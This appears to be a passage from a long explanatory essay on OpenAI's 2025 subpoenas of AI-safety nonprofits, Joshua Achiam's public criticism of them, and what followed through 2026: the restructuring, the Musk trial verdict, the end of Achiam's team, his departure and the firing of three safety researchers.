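The comparison with 2025 is otherwise a good one. Johnston made it too, writing that OpenAI had once used similar tactics to silence its own employees and had now moved on to charities. The people affected also overlapped, because the subpoenas covered messages from former employees, whom OpenAI had promised to let speak. The main difference in the company's favour is that in 2025 it had a real opponent in court and some right to ask outsiders about him, while it had no comparable excuse for threatening people's equity.

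The company also responded very differently than in 2024, when Kwon had accepted blame for the delay. In 2025 he called the subpoenas routine and defended them twice. An apology would have done OpenAI very little harm by then, since Kwon himself regarded discovery as finished. thezvi wrote that he would be about 50 per cent less concerned about the incident if Altman promptly admitted that the lawyers had overstepped. One of thezvi's readers asked why, since Altman had apologised after earlier scandals and, in the reader's opinion, nothing of value had changed inside the company afterwards.

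### How people read the post

Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of OpenAI who writes as thezvi, gave some of the warmest praise. He wrote that everyone owed Achiam "a large debt of gratitude", though the two disagree about a lot. Mowshowitz's *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, written after Achiam became head of mission alignment, reviewed his past remarks. Achiam believed AI could threaten humanity's survival, but he put the chance of everyone dying within ten years at about one in a million. He also wrote that anyone who saw a 5–10 per cent or greater chance of AGI immediately and intentionally killing everyone was "absolutely not thinking clearly". Mowshowitz considered this dismissive and overconfident. He is also less convinced of OpenAI's good faith than Achiam is, but he believed Achiam was sincere.

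Other people thought Achiam deserved no credit, either because speaking up was his moral duty or because the post was meaningless. A commenter called Charles, whom thezvi quotes with approval, replied that these people had "bad world models", and said he was glad and surprised that someone in Achiam's job had the courage to post it. The argument from duty is weak, because people often fail to do their duty when they might lose their job, and Achiam is the only current employee whom either thezvi or Goldman quotes criticising the subpoenas. The complaint that the post was meaningless is harder to dismiss, because Achiam had asked for nothing. Another commenter, Simeon, congratulated him on his openness but expected no change while Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, remained at OpenAI.

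Achiam's colleagues may have been silent because they did not know what the company was doing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, suspected that "almost nobody" there had any idea. The San Francisco Standard had reported on the subpoenas in September, but even thezvi, who followed OpenAI's lobbying closely, came away from that coverage thinking the demands were limited to links with Musk and Zuckerberg.

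Helen Toner, who left OpenAI's board after its failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023, wrote that employees sometimes asked her what she now thought of the company. She found some of its work great, such as system cards (the reports on testing that accompany new models) and research on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. But she criticized the "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work. TechCrunch also reported that October on a split between OpenAI's researchers and its government affairs staff. Achiam may well have been right that most of his colleagues had good intentions, but a researcher's good intentions do little to restrain a legal or lobbying campaign run by other people.

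When Goldman contacted OpenAI for her article, the company referred her to Kwon's post, which does not mention Achiam. Neither she nor thezvi reports any reply to Achiam from Kwon or Altman.

### The risk to his career

Achiam's opening remark about his career started a separate argument. Many people thought it reflected badly on OpenAI that its head of mission alignment felt he was in danger for writing something so mild. Charles disagreed, saying that any employer can reasonably expect its staff not to discuss its "dirty laundry" in public without permission. thezvi agreed with Charles and added that it would be remarkable if anyone in Achiam's position felt sure that a company would not hold such a post against him. He also thought OpenAI's past behaviour made the risk obvious.

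The two views are compatible. Most companies would dislike a post like this one, but most do not appoint someone to look after a mission to benefit humanity, and few had recently threatened departing employees' savings to keep them quiet. Achiam also had a lot of money at stake. He testified in 2026 that he had held equity worth more than $10 million, according to Local News Matters. OpenAI's 2024 promise covered equity that had already vested, but it did not protect employees against losing their jobs.

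Kwon wrote in his first post that OpenAI had been clear with staff that they were free to give their views on regulation, even if they disagreed with the company's. As evidence he shared a post from the 2024 debate over SB 1047, in which OpenAI had told employees that they could sign a petition supporting the bill. That is more freedom than many companies allow. But Achiam had expressly declined to give his view of SB 53, and he criticised the company's conduct towards its opponents in a lawsuit, which Kwon's assurance did not clearly cover.

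The whistleblower section of SB 53 would not have protected Achiam either. It does not cover public posts, and his team did not do the kind of safety-risk work that qualifies an employee.

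## What happened afterwards, October 2025 to December 2026

There is no public record of OpenAI withdrawing, narrowing or apologising for the subpoenas. Kwon considered discovery closed by 10 October 2025, so by then the company had little left to withdraw. But the Future of Life Institute told Field that it received a subpoena as late as 2 October, about two months after OpenAI began sending them. Its president, Max Tegmark, had personally received another in August. Between those two subpoenas, a judge complained about the amount of discovery OpenAI wanted on Musk's bid, and Newsom signed SB 53. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, called the subpoenas "quite broad" and likened them to Encode's, which suggests that OpenAI had not become more restrained by October.

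Johnston was still giving interviews about his subpoena in 2026, and said it was a bit scary that such a valuable company had his address and questions for him. A later column, Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, listed the visit to Calvin's home alongside OpenAI's lobbying to weaken the European Union's AI Act and its support for an Illinois liability bill. That bill would have shielded OpenAI from liability for serious harm caused by its models if the company had not acted recklessly or intentionally and agreed to publish safety reports. To an outsider, the subpoena now looked like part of a lobbying campaign, whatever OpenAI's lawyers had wanted from it. The columnist, who discloses that his boyfriend works at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, predicted that the public would grow angrier the more OpenAI tried to stifle regulation. Achiam had worried about much the same thing.

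### The restructuring goes through

OpenAI completed its restructuring in late October 2025, less than three weeks after Achiam's thread. Microsoft received 27 per cent of the new public benefit corporation and the nonprofit kept control, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. The nonprofit's stake was about 26 per cent. The size of that stake was one of the questions that Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation had felt the subpoenas were drawing attention away from.

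The attorneys general of Delaware and California did not object to the plan. Delaware's said so in a letter, and California's signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. Under the terms they negotiated, a safety committee of the nonprofit could stop the release of a model, and the corporation's directors had to consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety and security. Encode had complained that directors would have to weigh stockholders' interests, and the terms dealt with that complaint only on those questions. Most of the critics had wanted the nonprofit's assets protected from this kind of change altogether, so they still lost on the main point. But two state governments thought the plan needed safety terms, which makes it hard to maintain that only an ally of Musk would have worried about it.

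In April 2026, the month Musk's case went to trial, Kwon wrote to the same two attorneys general asking them to investigate Musk. That was a more direct way to pursue the company's suspicions than subpoenaing small charities, and an attorney general can demand documents without giving a company its critics' correspondence.

### The trial and the missing link to Musk

Musk went to trial with a much smaller case than he had filed. Mekelburg and Burnson (2026) reported in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* that he dropped his fraud claims just before it began. He still accused OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping with the breach. He wanted the defendants to give up as much as $134 billion, which he said should go to the charity and not to him. He also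 wanted Altman and Brockman removed and past transactions unwound.

The jury was asked to decide Musk's claims but not OpenAI's counterclaims, which had given the company a legal reason to look for people secretly helping Musk. So the trial never tested the theory behind the subpoenas, that some of OpenAI's critics belonged to a campaign run by Musk.

Musk had asked the judge to exclude evidence about xAI's business and its bid for OpenAI. Gonzalez Rogers mostly refused in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), because Musk's credibility and financial incentives were "directly at issue". She warned both sides against turning the case into a separate trial about xAI, but she did not exclude the deposition testimony and exhibits that Musk had objected to. OpenAI could therefore argue, without anything from Encode's files, that Musk was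 suing a competitor for his own benefit. This supports Achiam's view that the company could fight Musk without going after small nonprofits.

The order ruled on eleven motions about evidence, none of them about Musk's relations with the advocacy groups. No public evidence has emerged, at the trial or elsewhere, that he funded or directed Encode or the Midas Project. The links that did exist were public. Musk's past donations to the Future of Life Institute were known before OpenAI sent any subpoenas. Stuart Russell, who had endorsed Encode's brief, became Musk's expert on AI safety. The judge allowed Russell to testify about the power of AI, its risks and the incentives to build it, but barred a fourth opinion, about potential catastrophe, that relied on other people's estimates of the chance of human extinction.

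Musk and the safety groups were on the same side in the sense that both opposed the restructuring, and someone sympathetic to Kwon could see Russell's role as a sign of that. But Musk's lawyers had to name Russell to the court in order to use him, and his work for them isn't evidence of who paid for Encode.

The lack of evidence does not fully clear the groups. The trial would probably not have exposed a secret donor even if there had been one, because Encode had produced no documents, a magistrate judge had made OpenAI wait for discovery about the bid, and the counterclaims were not before the jury. Still, OpenAI was responsible for supporting its suspicion, and it never publicly did.

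### A verdict about dates

On 18 May 2026 all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). They had deliberated for about two hours after a three-week trial. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed Musk's claims.

The argument was about when the alleged harm took place. Musk had filed his federal lawsuit in August 2024. OpenAI argued that the harm he alleged had happened before certain cut-off dates, which fell between August 2021 and August 2022 depending on the claim, according to The American Bazaar. Musk had maintained that he concluded only in 2023 that OpenAI was turning into a for-profit venture. The jury sided with OpenAI. Its verdict form contains answers only on timing, not on whether anyone had betrayed the charity, The Decoder (2026) reported.

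OpenAI won the lawsuit, but the jury did not decide whether it had broken its duties as a charity. The verdict therefore neither supported nor undermined Encode's legal argument, and it did not show that OpenAI's critics had been wrong about the restructuring. The jury also never heard what the attorneys general had decided. The judge had excluded their decisions because nobody from either office would be there for cross-examination, and she noted the statement in California's memorandum that it had "no impact on any other case".

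Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. DW reported that the judge thought an appeal would be difficult, because the date his time to sue ran out was a question of fact, and appeals courts are reluctant to overturn a jury's factual findings. She said so much evidence supported the jury's finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". No ruling on an appeal had become public by early December 2026.

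Calvin commented on the verdict that week but not on his subpoena. He told TIME, in *Musk’s Failed OpenAI Lawsuit Underscores xAI’s Struggles*, that xAI was renting out computing power because too few people wanted its models, and that this was "clearly not good" for the company. His criticism of xAI is some evidence that he was not secretly allied with Musk, but it is not conclusive.

### Achiam's new title

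In February 2026 Platformer revealed that OpenAI had disbanded the mission alignment team in the preceding weeks and moved its seven employees to other teams. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist". The news was public by 12 February, four months after his thread (Panda, 2026, *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*).

OpenAI described the change as routine reorganisation and said the team's members would do similar work elsewhere. Achiam wrote in a blog post that he would support the mission by studying how AI would change the world, which is a different job from his previous one. Data Phoenix described the old team as also responsible for making sure that OpenAI's internal operations were consistent with its mission. If that is right, the reorganisation ended the part of Achiam's role that concerned the company's own behaviour, which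 he had written about in October.

Three months later, Achiam testified for OpenAI on 13 May, the last day of testimony. He told the jury that Musk had called him a "jackass" for questioning a race to AGI. Musk had earlier testified that he might have said something friendly like "don't be a jackass", but denied calling anybody one, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. Achiam insisted that it "was not friendly". He also praised Altman and Brockman and said the company was irretrievably committed to its mission.

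Musk's lawyer, Alexandra Eynon, used her cross-examination to show how much money Achiam had made. Lopatto reported that he had sold more than $10 million of shares and still held millions of dollars' worth. This gave the jury a reason to discount his praise, though it doesn't make the jackass story less likely to be true.

Local News Matters' account of the cross-examination does not mention the October thread. Eynon could have used it against Achiam, who was vouching for OpenAI's commitment to humanity but had warned seven months earlier that the company might become "a frightening power". But Achiam had also written in the thread that Musk was "out to get us", which a lawyer for Musk may not have wanted to read to a jury.

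### His departure

Achiam left OpenAI in July 2026, as Wired reported, and gave no single reason for leaving. He does not appear to have commented publicly on the subpoenas again.

Some people saw Achiam's new title and his exit as a punishment, or at least a sidelining. 徐 (2026), in *OpenAI权力洗牌*, a Chinese trade article about a power reshuffle at OpenAI, cited Silicon Valley analysts who thought the futurist job was a demotion presented as a promotion. 徐 contrasted Achiam with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped draft the US government's AI Action Plan. Ball joined OpenAI on 6 July to run a new team on the company's strategic future. His team covers both public policy and the lab's governance, and he reports to Kwon, the executive who had defended the subpoenas.

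The timing is the best evidence for retaliation, and there is very little other evidence. Achiam had written that he might be risking his career, he lost his team within four months, and he was gone within nine. The article does not name its analysts or explain who made the decision. It also says that Achiam lost a veto over the company's operations, but there is no other sign that he ever had one. Neither Achiam nor anyone with direct knowledge has publicly said that he lost his team because of the thread.

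The evidence for an ordinary reorganisation is somewhat better. OpenAI's own explanation counts for little, because the company would probably have given the same one if it were punishing Achiam. But it moved the whole team, found other work for its members and kept Achiam in a senior post. It then chose him to testify about its commitment to safety in the most important trial in its history. That would have been a strange risk to take with someone it wanted to punish for disloyalty, since Musk's lawyers could question him under oath.

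His departure was also one of several. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who stayed less than a year. None of them is known for criticising the subpoenas. So many exits might point to a wider problem with how OpenAI treats safety staff, but they make it less likely that Achiam left because of one post on X. Reorganisation seems the more probable explanation, though OpenAI may have lost patience with him without leaving a written record.

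### The dismissals of October 2026

On 9 October 2026, a day short of a year after Achiam's thread, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

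The 2026 dispute is about what three employees told an outside organisation and whether they had permission. Achiam had disclosed nothing. He gave a personal opinion about demands that Calvin had already published, and OpenAI could have objected only to his expressing it. The dispute therefore doesn't prove that he was right to be afraid. OpenAI enforced a rule that most companies have, if its account is accurate. If the researchers' account is accurate, it fired people for doing their work with an evaluator, which would be considerably worse than objecting to a post on X.

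SB 53, in force since January, may not have helped them, because its whistleblower section does not cover reports to an outside evaluator like METR. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement on safety. That could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds to fire them, because colleagues considering whether to raise their own objections cannot check the investigation's findings.
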